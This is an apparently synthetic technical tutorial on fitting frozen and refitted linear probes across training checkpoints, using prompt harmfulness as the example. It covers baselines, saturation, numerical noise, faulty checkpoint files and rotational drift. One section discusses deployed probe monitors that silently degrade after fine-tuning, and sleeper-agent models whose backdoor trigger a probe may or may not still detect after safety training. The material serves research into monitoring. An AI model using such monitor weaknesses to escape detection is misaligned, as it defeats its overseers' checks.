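# Frozen and Refitted Probes Across Training Checkpoints: What a Model Encodes and What It Uses

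## What a probe measures and why training complicates it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement, from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information is present at some point in the network's computation. They also use them to follow a property during training, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A score may fall just because the property has moved to a different place inside the network, and it may stay steady because the probe is reading information that no longer affects what the network does.

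Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, in many thousands of small steps. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The same prompt generally produces different activations at different checkpoints, which complicates what a probe measures.

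### Reading harmfulness from an activation

Take one property as the running example: whether a user's prompt is harmful. A linear probe for it computes a score from the activation *h*:

score = *w* · *h* + *c*

Here *w* is a vector of the same length as *h*, and *c* is a constant. To fit the probe, a researcher collects prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and picks the *w* and *c* that best separate the two groups. The model's weights do not change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, took the activation at the last token of each prompt, used up to 1,000 prompts per property, and held back 30% of them for testing. If the property is a quantity, researchers use a linear regressor instead of a classifier. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses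 one to read how deeply brackets are nested.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 2.1 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.9 and −1.3. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC far below 0.5 does not mean that the information is missing. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that reversing the sign of the score turns an AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so a probe with an AUC of 0.1 ranks the prompts as informatively as one with an AUC of 0.9.

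Adding the constant *c* to every score doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't affect the AUC. But it matters a great deal for a monitor that acts when the score crosses a threshold. A probe can keep the same AUC from one checkpoint to the next and still start flagging nearly everything.

### Decodability

A property is decodable to the extent that a freshly fitted probe of a stated kind predicts it on held-out data. The kind of probe matters because information can be present in a form that a given probe cannot use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare a picture of a lion with a hex dump of the image file. The hex dump contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person facing the lion. Linear probes measure something closer to this usefulness than to the total amount of information. A layer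 can only keep or lose information about the input, yet when Alain and Bengio fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. The layers gradually put information that was already in the input into a form that a linear classifier could use.

A probe can score well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small digit recogniser with random initial weights. Anyone who reports high decodability at an early checkpoint should therefore also report the score for the untrained network. A poor score is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a more flexible probe might succeed where a linear one fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms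 of neural networks, lists concluding "not encoded" from low probe accuracy as an improper inference.

### Causal use

Whether the model does anything with the information is a separate matter. A model makes causal use of a property when its output depends, in its ordinary computation, on the information in question. A network with only two numbers in its activation is enough to pull the two notions apart:

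activation: *h* = (*a*, *b*)  
output: *y* = 3*a*

Let *b* be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Let *a* be 1 if the prompt contains the word "bomb" and 0 otherwise, and let a positive *y* mean that the network refuses to answer. A probe with *w* = (0, 1) and *c* = 0 returns *b*, so its AUC is 1. But the output rule doesn't include *b*, so changing *b* never affects whether the network refuses.

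Prompts containing "bomb" are harmful more often than most, so this network's refusals will line up with harmfulness fairly well. Agreement between an accurate harmfulness probe and the model's refusals is therefore not evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. To get such evidence, researchers intervene by deleting the information from the activations (ablation or, more thoroughly, erasure) or altering it, and see whether the output changes.

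It also matters which output researchers measure. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, construct a case with two possible answers, where the correct one, *Z*, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so it always chooses answer 0. A probe on the internal state gives the correct answer whenever the model is wrong. The score for answer 1 also reveals *Z* exactly, so the model has not discarded the information on the way to the output, even though its choice does not depend on *Z*. Similarly, the probability of a refusal might vary with a prompt's harmfulness even when the most likely reply stays the same.

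*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies different directions in language models' activation space for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can lead models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. A harmfulness probe therefore measures something different from a refusal probe, but a researcher cannot tell which of the two a probe has learned to detect if the model refuses every harmful training example and accepts every harmless one.

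### From thermometers to causal tests

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language systems. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe under that name a year later. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once, and they prevented the probes' training signal from reaching the model. They also probed Inception v3, an image classifier, at four points during its two weeks of training. Many later studies catalogued what a classifier could extract from each layer of a language model.

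In a review, Belinkov asks whether a model uses the information a probe finds, which early work had largely taken for granted. The evidence was mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, which improved its subject-verb agreement on examples designed to test it. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property from the activations did not always reduce performance much, even when a probe could predict that property accurately. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could learn to predict a property even when the models had been trained on data in which it was useless for the task.

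It is now widely accepted that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from it. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information that later computation never uses, and they recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that examining the probe's weights more closely does not solve this problem. The study split a truth probe into smaller features and found that those best aligned with the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Features chosen by both their alignment and how they activate flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as features chosen by alignment alone.

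Most measurements of how this gap changes during training date from 2026. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, knew of no earlier study that had measured the causal side across training. In Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints, Xun found that probes reached an AUC of at least 0.99 from training step 1,000 onward at all six model sizes. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. Ravulapalli and Chadha, also studying Pythia, found that a probe-guided push corrected about 2% of one model's wrong answers early in training and 67% at the end. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ and Xun's main measure uses a push of length one, while Ravulapalli and Chadha's push is half as long as the activation.

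### Frozen and refitted probes

Anyone who follows harmfulness through training has to decide what happens to the probe when the checkpoint changes. A frozen probe keeps the *w* and *c* from one checkpoint and applies them unchanged to the others. For a refitted probe (some papers write "retrained"), the researcher fits a new *w* and *c* on each checkpoint's own activations. With *t* for the checkpoint under study and 0 for the one where the frozen probe comes from:

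frozen: score = *w*₀ · *h*ₜ + *c*₀  
refitted: score = *w*ₜ · *h*ₜ + *c*ₜ

The frozen probe tests whether the property is still encoded in the same direction. The refitted probe tests whether it can be linearly decoded at all, but neither probe tests whether the model uses it.

The two-number network shows how each can mislead. Suppose further training swaps the two slots, so that *h* = (*b*, *a*), and changes the output rule to match, so that *y* is three times the second number. The outputs stay the same. The frozen probe still reads the second slot, which now holds the word "bomb", so its AUC falls. Refitting the probe restores its AUC to 1. Ordinary training doesn't prevent such drift, because it acts on outputs and later layers can change to match earlier ones.

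Suppose instead that the early checkpoint computed *y* = 3*b*, so its refusals depended on harmfulness itself, and that later training replaced this with *y* = 3*a* while leaving *b* in place. Both probes have an AUC of 1 before and after the change, even though the model has stopped using harmfulness to compute *y*.

In real models, frozen and refitted probes give visibly different curves. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, probing for which of several items listed in the prompt belonged to the name in the question. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. The refitted probe lost about half as much accuracy, so a reader with only the frozen probe's curve might have mistaken the whole drop of 0.150 for lost information. Ravulapalli and Chadha rightly decline to divide the drop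 into a part due to movement and a part due to loss.

A refitted probe can track the truth less reliably than a frozen one, so it isn't simply a corrected version. Jayabahu had a language model play a game in which it should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and lie about it to a rival. The weights stayed fixed while the instructions varied over 14 wordings. On the rival trials, probes refitted for each wording had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some instructions had inverted the model's representation of the truth. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The probes were trained only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same, so a probe could learn either one. In another comparison, on a task where the model had to work out the bit itself, refitted probes did better, reaching 1.000, while frozen probes fell as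 low as 0.282. Jayabahu writes that "refitting and freezing answer different questions" and recommends reporting both.

A compromise between a frozen probe and a refitted one is to train the old probe for a few more steps after each change to the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this method where the probe's score is part of the training objective.

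### Why AI safety researchers care

Whether a probe still works after further training matters in practice because developers already run probes as monitors on deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the monitors in Google's user-facing Gemini models. Such a probe adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. But developers keep updating their models, and a monitor that worked on one version may fail on the next without anyone noticing.

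Duan measured how often this happens, using frozen probes for four safety-related properties on two open models. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, and in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. In the 42 cases that Duan checked, newly fitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was mostly still there, but the old probe no longer matched how the model encoded it. This is good news for monitoring, where causal use hardly matters because a monitor needs to flag the right prompts whether or not the model acts on the signal the monitor reads.

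The other reason, which is harder to satisfy, is that people want to know whether a disposition that a model picks up early in training survives later training, especially training meant to remove it. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a sign that the year is 2024. A linear probe picked out the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. If a developer with such a probe gives the model more safety training and the frozen probe then fails, the disposition may be gone, or its representation may have moved. If a refitted probe succeeds, the disposition may be intact, or the model may still represent the trigger but no longer act on it. The developer needs to know whether the representation still affects the model's behavior, and probe scores don't measure that.

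## How to fit and score both probes across checkpoints

Along each curve, nothing but the checkpoint should change. Between the two curves, the only difference should be whether the researcher refits the probe. Most of the procedure follows from those two requirements:

1. Fix the property and label every prompt.
2. Split the prompts once into training, selection and test sets, keeping related prompts in the same set.
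3. Choose a layer and a token position on the selection set, and use them at every checkpoint.
4. Fit the frozen probe at a named reference checkpoint.
5. Refit at every other checkpoint on the same prompts, with the same regularization and training budget.
6. Score both probes on the same test prompts, and plot both curves with intervals.

### Labels and splits

Harmfulness is convenient to track because the label depends only on the prompt. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever checkpoint processes it. Other labels depend on the model, such as whether it will solve a given problem. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) train probes to predict this in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, and they get the labels by sampling answers from the model and counting how many are right. If later training teaches the model to solve a problem it used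 to fail, the label changes, and a frozen probe can start getting that problem wrong even though the model's activation on it hasn't changed. Anyone tracking a property like this has to say which checkpoint supplied the labels.

Related prompts belong in the same split. If the training set contains a paraphrase of a test prompt, a probe can score well just by picking up the shared wording. Pairs that differ in a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", can lower the score if they are separated, because the most similar training sentence then has the opposite label. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, uses pairs like these and keeps both halves in the same fold when cross-validating. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, carried frozen harmfulness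 probes across 16 public language-model updates. They checked their splits for overlap and found eight pairs of prompts in different splits that were identical apart from capitals and spacing.

The split should also stay the same at every checkpoint, so that differences between checkpoints don't come from an easier or harder test set. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) splits two datasets by a hash of each text (a short code computed from its content), which gives every run the same split without a stored list.

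### Layer and position

Shire and Kim choose the layer and the regularization strength together, by AUC on held-out prompts, using only the model before the update. Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness through 39 public checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B. They used layer 15 at every checkpoint because it gave the highest AUC in the finished Instruct model. Either choice favours the checkpoint used to make it. The best layer at the end of training may be mediocre at step 1,000, so a low early score at layer 15 could mean that harmfulness was easier to read at another layer.

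It is better to fix one layer for the main curves and print the full grid of layers by checkpoints beside them. Picking the best layer at each checkpoint makes it hard to separate movement across layers from changes in quality. If the AUC at layer 10 falls from 0.95 to 0.85 during training while the AUC at layer 14 rises from 0.88 to 0.95, the best-layer curve starts and ends at 0.95, although the encoding has changed a good deal. Picking the highest of 32 noisy scores also inflates the result.

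Researchers should select layers using prompts the probe was not trained on. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labelling of 2,000 prompts perfectly, so a high training score alone is very weak evidence that the probe will work on new prompts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) keeps the layers where a probe reaches an AUC of at least 0.95 on its own training data, so it adds a held-out test of those layers.

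Token positions are hard to match between pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Assistants are designed to receive prompts inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper of special tokens. The last token is then part of the wrapper, while in raw text it is the end of the user's request. In part of their study, Shire and Kim gave both models the same raw text. In another part, they used each assistant's own template and averaged the activations over the user's words only. The surrounding text still changed along with the weights in three pairs of models, and they do not try to separate the two effects. A series of checkpoints that spans pretraining and post-training should keep one format throughout or include a checkpoint scored in both formats.

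### Fitting the two probes

Researchers usually standardize activations before fitting a probe, by subtracting each component's mean *m* and dividing by its standard deviation *s*. Those numbers are part of the probe. With them written out, the two scores become:

frozen: score = *w*₀ · (*h*ₜ − *m*₀)/*s*₀ + *c*₀  
refitted: score = *w*ₜ · (*h*ₜ − *m*ₜ)/*s*ₜ + *c*ₜ

Shire and Kim freeze the probe's weights, constant, means, standard deviations, layer and threshold. Recomputing *m* and *s* at each checkpoint but keeping *w*₀ gives a hybrid that automatically corrects for shifts and stretches. The hybrid can make a useful third curve, but it isn't a frozen probe, and software that standardizes by default can produce it by accident.

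Standardizing also keeps the regularization comparable across checkpoints. Shire and Kim's probe minimizes ½‖*w*‖² + *C* × (total error on the training prompts), where a smaller *C* favors small weights more strongly. If every activation halves, *w* has to double to give the same scores, which quadruples the penalty on it, so the same *C* regularizes more heavily. This is a concern over a training run, where Maruyama and Pace found that the variance of activations around their class average fell by several orders of magnitude. Tuning *C* separately at each checkpoint is defensible but often unnecessary. Shire and Kim tried eight values between 0.0001 and 1 and chose 0.001 or 0.003 for every model on which they fitted probes.

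A refitted probe that gets more prompts or more optimization steps than the frozen one will look better for reasons unrelated to the checkpoint. The two probes are identical at the reference checkpoint, so their curves must meet there. If they don't, the pipeline differs between the two probes.

### Choosing the reference checkpoint

A frozen probe from an early checkpoint shows how long the early encoding lasts, and one from the final checkpoint shows when the final encoding appeared. To measure both, a researcher can fit a probe at each checkpoint, score it at every checkpoint, and collect the scores in a matrix, where entry (*i*, *j*) is the AUC at checkpoint *j* of the probe from checkpoint *i*. Each row is one frozen curve, and the diagonal is the refitted curve. The matrix takes little compute once the activations are on disk. For 39 checkpoints, it requires 39 fits and 1,521 scorings,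 and each scoring is one dot product per prompt.

Maruyama and Pace computed several rows of such a matrix for harmfulness. Their probe is the vector from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones, so it has almost nothing to tune. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked well throughout pretraining but degraded in post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked in both later pretraining and post-training. Directions from the post-trained models also began to work on pretraining checkpoints at about step 80,000, which suggests that post-training did not build its harmfulness direction from scratch. A researcher who had only the step-1,000 row could have concluded that post-training destroyed the encoding of harmfulness, while one who had only the step-80,000 row could have concluded that post-training barely changed it.

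The row from initialization is stranger, because that direction did poorly at the early checkpoints but reached a high AUC at later ones, after training had changed nearly everything about the model. Maruyama and Pace think this happened because their test prompts contain telltale words, and as the activations became more organized, even a crude direction lined up with those words well enough to score high. They do not think the direction had captured harmfulness in advance.

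### Scores and intervals

A uniform shift in the scores can sharply reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold without changing the AUC. In one of Shire and Kim's updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC changed by less than 0.006. The plot for the frozen probe should therefore show both the AUC and accuracy at the original threshold. The refitted probe's accuracy at its new threshold doesn't show whether the old threshold still works.

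Since every checkpoint sees the same test prompts, the confidence interval for the difference in AUC between two checkpoints should be paired. The researcher draws a random sample of test prompts with replacement, computes the AUC at both checkpoints on that sample, and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions (Shire and Kim use 5,000), the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. A prompt that is hard at one checkpoint is usually hard at the other, so much of the sampling noise cancels when the AUCs are subtracted. Separate intervals for the two checkpoints can therefore overlap even when the paired interval excludes zero.

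This interval doesn't account for variation from the choice of the original split. Reblitz-Richardson repeated one probe series with four random splits. Average accuracy first reached 0.70 at step 4,000 for two of them and at step 7,000 for the other two. A study using only one split would have reported just one of these steps, perhaps as the point when the model acquired the concept.

### Baselines

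A probe can score well without reading anything that training put into the model. Four baselines help to find out how well.

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher randomly reassigns the training labels, refits the probe, and scores it on the true test labels. Maruyama and Pace did this 20 times and got an average AUC of 0.512, close to chance. Scores varied more between runs at later checkpoints, where activations fall into well-separated groups and a slight imbalance in the shuffled labels can line up with the gap between them. A single shuffled run can therefore score high or low by luck, so the spread is worth plotting along with the mean.

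**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's score comes from its own capacity to memorize. Their example is part-of-speech tagging. They gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define:

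selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results on ELMo, a language model from 2018, show why the second number matters (the control accuracy in the last row follows from the other two figures):

| Probe | Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
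| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The small neural network is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe, but it is much better at memorizing arbitrary labels. Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognize in layer 1. Checkpoints can differ in the same way, so the control probe also needs to be refitted at each one.

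Harmfulness needs a different control because each prompt has one label and normally occurs once, so a probe can't memorize labels word by word. The random labels have to follow something that repeats, such as the topic or the source dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. It probes internal states from along a model's written reasoning, where the positive label is more common at earlier positions. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they detected more than position. For harmfulness, one could similarly shuffle labels within each topic.

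*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on a control task, which by Hewitt and Liang's measure would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. High accuracy on random labels may come partly from the model's own representation, which may make word identity very easy to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. That number is higher when a probe needs a lot of data or a complicated rule, and the method does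 not require tuning the probe for selectivity. For a linear probe on a fixed set of prompts, I still think selectivity is easier to interpret, as long as it isn't treated as a measure of the probe alone.

An untrained network's random weights scramble the input but mostly keep different words distinct, which can be enough for a probe to score well. Maruyama and Pace found harmfulness AUCs of around 0.9 near initialization, before the model could have learned what harm is. Their harmful prompts came from one dataset (BeaverTails) and their harmless ones from another (Alpaca), so anything that distinguishes the datasets also predicts the label.

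Maruyama and Pace tested that explanation by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. Early AUCs fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but stayed near 1 for prompts about violence and privacy even at initialization, so the rewriting had left some cue in place. Scores for the untrained model came close to chance only on test sets whose harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure. When they also paraphrased the harmless copies, early scores were high again. Sentence form alone was apparently enough to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

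A **surface-feature classifier** is a baseline that predicts the label directly from the text, usually from word counts, without using the network. Reblitz-Richardson fitted this baseline to four sets of sentence pairs from a study of OLMo-2 1B, another open model. Word counts alone gave an accuracy of 0.86 for morally loaded words, 0.80 for sentiment, 0.63 for moral judgements that depend on context, and 0.59 for grammaticality. During training, the probes passed 0.70 in the same order, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 6,000. The order in which these concepts seem to emerge may therefore largely reflect how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels in each dataset.

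The last two baselines are both needed. On the morally loaded words, the untrained network scored 0.586, so a reader who saw only that baseline would credit training with nearly all of the eventual 0.95, even though word counts reach 0.86 without a model.

### Saturation and fragility

Reblitz-Richardson's probe for morally loaded words reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps of the series. Xun's probes on Pythia were at the ceiling by the first checkpoint tested. Once a probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its score can't show further improvement, and it can't show erosion until the classes begin to overlap, so the representation can change a great deal while the score stays flat at 0.99.

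Reblitz-Richardson proposes fragility as a remedy. The method keeps the fitted probe, adds random noise of increasing size to the test activations, and records the critical noise σ*, the smallest noise level at which accuracy drops below 0.6. The levels run from 0.1 to 10 in the basic version and up to 100 in the extended one.

For a linear probe, the critical noise σ* essentially measures how far prompts are from the probe's boundary, and that distance can keep changing after accuracy stops changing. Noise with standard deviation σ in every component changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖*w*‖. A correctly classified prompt at distance *d* from the boundary therefore stays on the right side with probability Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every prompt were at the same distance, accuracy would fall to 0.6 when *d*/σ is about 0.25, so σ*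 would be roughly four times *d*.

Critical noise, σ*, is measured in the units of the activations, so doubling every activation doubles σ* without changing how well separated the classes are. Reblitz-Richardson found that this dependence on scale accounts for most of the headline result. Average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, as though the encoding were becoming steadily more brittle. Once each layer's activations were rescaled to a standard size, the figures were 13.8 and 15.0. Rescaling also shrank the apparent advantage of late layers over early ones, from a factor of between 7 and 15 to a factor of about 2.

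Rescaled critical noise is a safer measure than raw critical noise for comparing checkpoints, even within one layer. Raw critical noise fell in early, middle and late layers while the rescaled average held steady, which means that activations within a layer changed size between checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson recommends the rescaled measure for comparing layers and the raw one within a layer, including across checkpoints, but the advice to use raw values looks wrong for training series.

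One fragility result survives the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on three kinds of text: fables and folk tales, template sentences such as "Stealing is wrong", and Darwin. Probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases. Rescaled critical noise was 1.37 for the templates, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the natural texts, so training on templates left an encoding that was about as accurate but more fragile. The evidence is thin, since the interval for the difference between the templates and the tales runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

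A harder test may be more useful than a new metric. For moral judgements that depend on context (giving bread to a "hungry" stranger or a "wealthy" one), Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost no key words with them. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to about 0.82 between steps 2,000 and 9,000, well after the easier probe's accuracy had levelled off. In the finished model it was 0.848, compared with 0.598 for a word-count classifier on the same task.

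### How much movement is just noise

The same checkpoint can give slightly different activations on two runs because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which varies with the hardware and the number of prompts processed at once (the batch size). Khatri measured the effect on 768 probes across three models, varying the batch size and numerical precision. For probes that read the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points and AUC by at most 0.0005, and 0.076% of verdicts changed. At 32-bit precision, varying only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts.

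Probes that read the model's own output are less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts had changed, mostly because a rounding difference had made the model write different text. For a checkpoint series, probing the prompt or feeding every checkpoint the same fixed text is simpler.

Khatri did not measure how much a probe changes with a different training seed, so these figures are a lower limit on the noise. Sampling error is usually much larger. With 150 harmful and 150 harmless test prompts and an AUC of 0.9, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.018, roughly 35 times Khatri's largest change in AUC. Sampling error alone could therefore explain a dip of 0.01 between neighbouring checkpoints on a test set that small.

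### Checking the files

Before fitting anything, a researcher should confirm that each checkpoint file contains the intended model, because a wrong checkpoint can load without an error. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose weights had been saved under the wrong names. The file existed, had the right size, and gave a finite loss when training started, yet the weights had not reached the model. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a conversion step that transposed some of the weight matrices in gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so no shape check caught the error, but it was visible in the loss, which started at 17.08 instead of 1.48.

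The remedy is to run a few fixed prompts through each checkpoint and compare the logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) with those from the original training software or another trusted copy. If there is no trusted copy, the loss on a fixed passage of text should at least follow a plausible curve across checkpoints.

Duplicate weights are harder to notice, because a duplicated checkpoint still works normally as a model. Xun hashed every checkpoint's weights, required all the hashes to differ, and found that a widely used copy of Pythia-2.8B had the same weights under different step numbers. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* traces the fault. In some of the files, every checkpoint is the same and nearly matches the final step of a sister model trained on deduplicated data. In a probe study, such files would produce frozen and refitted curves that coincide and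 stay flat, which could be mistaken for a clean finding.

Other files in that release, whose weights are split into several parts, are copies of the sister model at the matching step. These copies differ from one step to the next, so comparing hashes within the series would miss them. The researcher also has to compare hashes with the sister model's. Comparing hashes can't detect a faulty checkpoint that isn't a copy of another. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that step 116,000 of Pythia-1B is faulty in the public release and leaves out every measurement that involves it. A sudden dip at one checkpoint, with full recovery at the next, is a reason to check the file before looking for a cause in training.

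## Why a frozen probe fails: rotation, shift or lost information

Suppose the checkpoint files are sound, and the AUC of a harmfulness probe frozen at step 10,000 has fallen from 0.98 to 0.86 by step 50,000. The encoding of harmfulness may have rotated away from the probe's direction, or the model may have lost information, so that harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart in every direction. A uniform shift of the activations wouldn't lower the AUC, but it can cause a monitor with a fixed threshold to misclassify prompts.

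### A model of drift

Assume that each prompt's activation at checkpoint *t* depends on its activation at the reference checkpoint through an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

*h*ₜ = *A* *h*₀ + *b*

The matrix *A* can rotate and stretch the activations, and the vector *b* shifts them all equally. Putting this into the frozen score gives:

*w*₀ · *h*ₜ + *c*₀ = (*A*ᵀ*w*₀) · *h*₀ + (*w*₀ · *b* + *c*₀)

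So the frozen probe now scores prompts as a probe with weights *A*ᵀ*w*₀ would have scored them at the old checkpoint. The matrix *A* can change the AUC because it changes the weights, while the shift *b* only adds the same constant to every score and so has no effect on the AUC.

If *A* has an inverse, refitting can restore every prompt's old score, using weights *w*ₜ = (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*₀ and constant *c*ₜ = *c*₀ − *w*ₜ · *b*. If *A* removes the component of the activations along the direction that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, it has no inverse, and no linear probe can recover the distinction.

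Drift between checkpoints is never exactly affine. The part that an affine map doesn't capture varies from prompt to prompt and adds noise to the probe's scores, so a rotation or shift usually comes with some loss of information.

### Why training leaves the representation free to rotate

In the two-number network, swapping the slots broke the frozen probe without changing a single output. Transformers allow the same thing with any rotation. Let *Q* be an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, so that *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity. Suppose every activation *h* in the residual stream becomes *Qh*. A later layer that used to compute *Wh* can change its weights to *WQ*ᵀ, and then

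*WQ*ᵀ*Qh* = *Wh*

The layer also has to rotate whatever it adds back to the stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that the rotations cancel exactly only if the token embeddings, all the layers and the output head share the same rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the cancellation numerically, to about fourteen decimal places. It also shows that rotating the stream without adjusting the later weights changes what the network computes.

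Transformers normalize each activation before a layer reads it, so the normalization has to preserve the rotation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its size. A rotation doesn't change the size, so RMSNorm preserves it once the learned scaling factors have been moved into the neighboring weights, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. Older models such as Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the components and so treats one direction differently from the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to fix this by first rewriting the network in an equivalent RMSNorm form. In a LayerNorm model, adding the same number to every component of the stream doesn't affect the output, because the next normalization subtracts it, but it generally shifts a frozen probe's score.

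The training loss is the same for every rotated copy of a network, so two checkpoints can give identical answers to every prompt while a frozen probe works on one and does no better than chance on the other. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle, so a probe would pick up almost none of its original signal after a random rotation. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce a random rotation, but the loss doesn't penalize rotating the signal away from the direction the probe reads.

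### What each change does to the scores

To put numbers on this, let the average harmful prompt lie 1.5 noise standard deviations on one side of the probe's boundary and the average harmless prompt 1.5 on the other. Assume the noise is normally distributed and equally large in every direction. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983. If the line between the class averages rotates by an angle θ away from the frozen direction, the probe picks up only part of the separation:

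AUC = Φ(3 cos θ / √2)

A refitted probe follows the rotation and keeps its 0.983.

| Change since the reference checkpoint | Frozen AUC | Frozen accuracy, old threshold | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.933 | 0.983 |
| Rotation by 45° | 0.933 | 0.856 | 0.983 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.856 | 0.773 | 0.983 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.983 |
| Shift of 2 standard deviations against the harmful class | 0.983 | 0.654 | 0.983 |
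| Class averages move in from ±1.5 to ±0.75 | 0.856 | 0.773 | 0.856 |

The first 45° of rotation lowers the AUC by only 0.05, but the next 45° lowers it by another 0.43. Beyond 90° the ranking reverses, and at 120° the AUC is 0.144.

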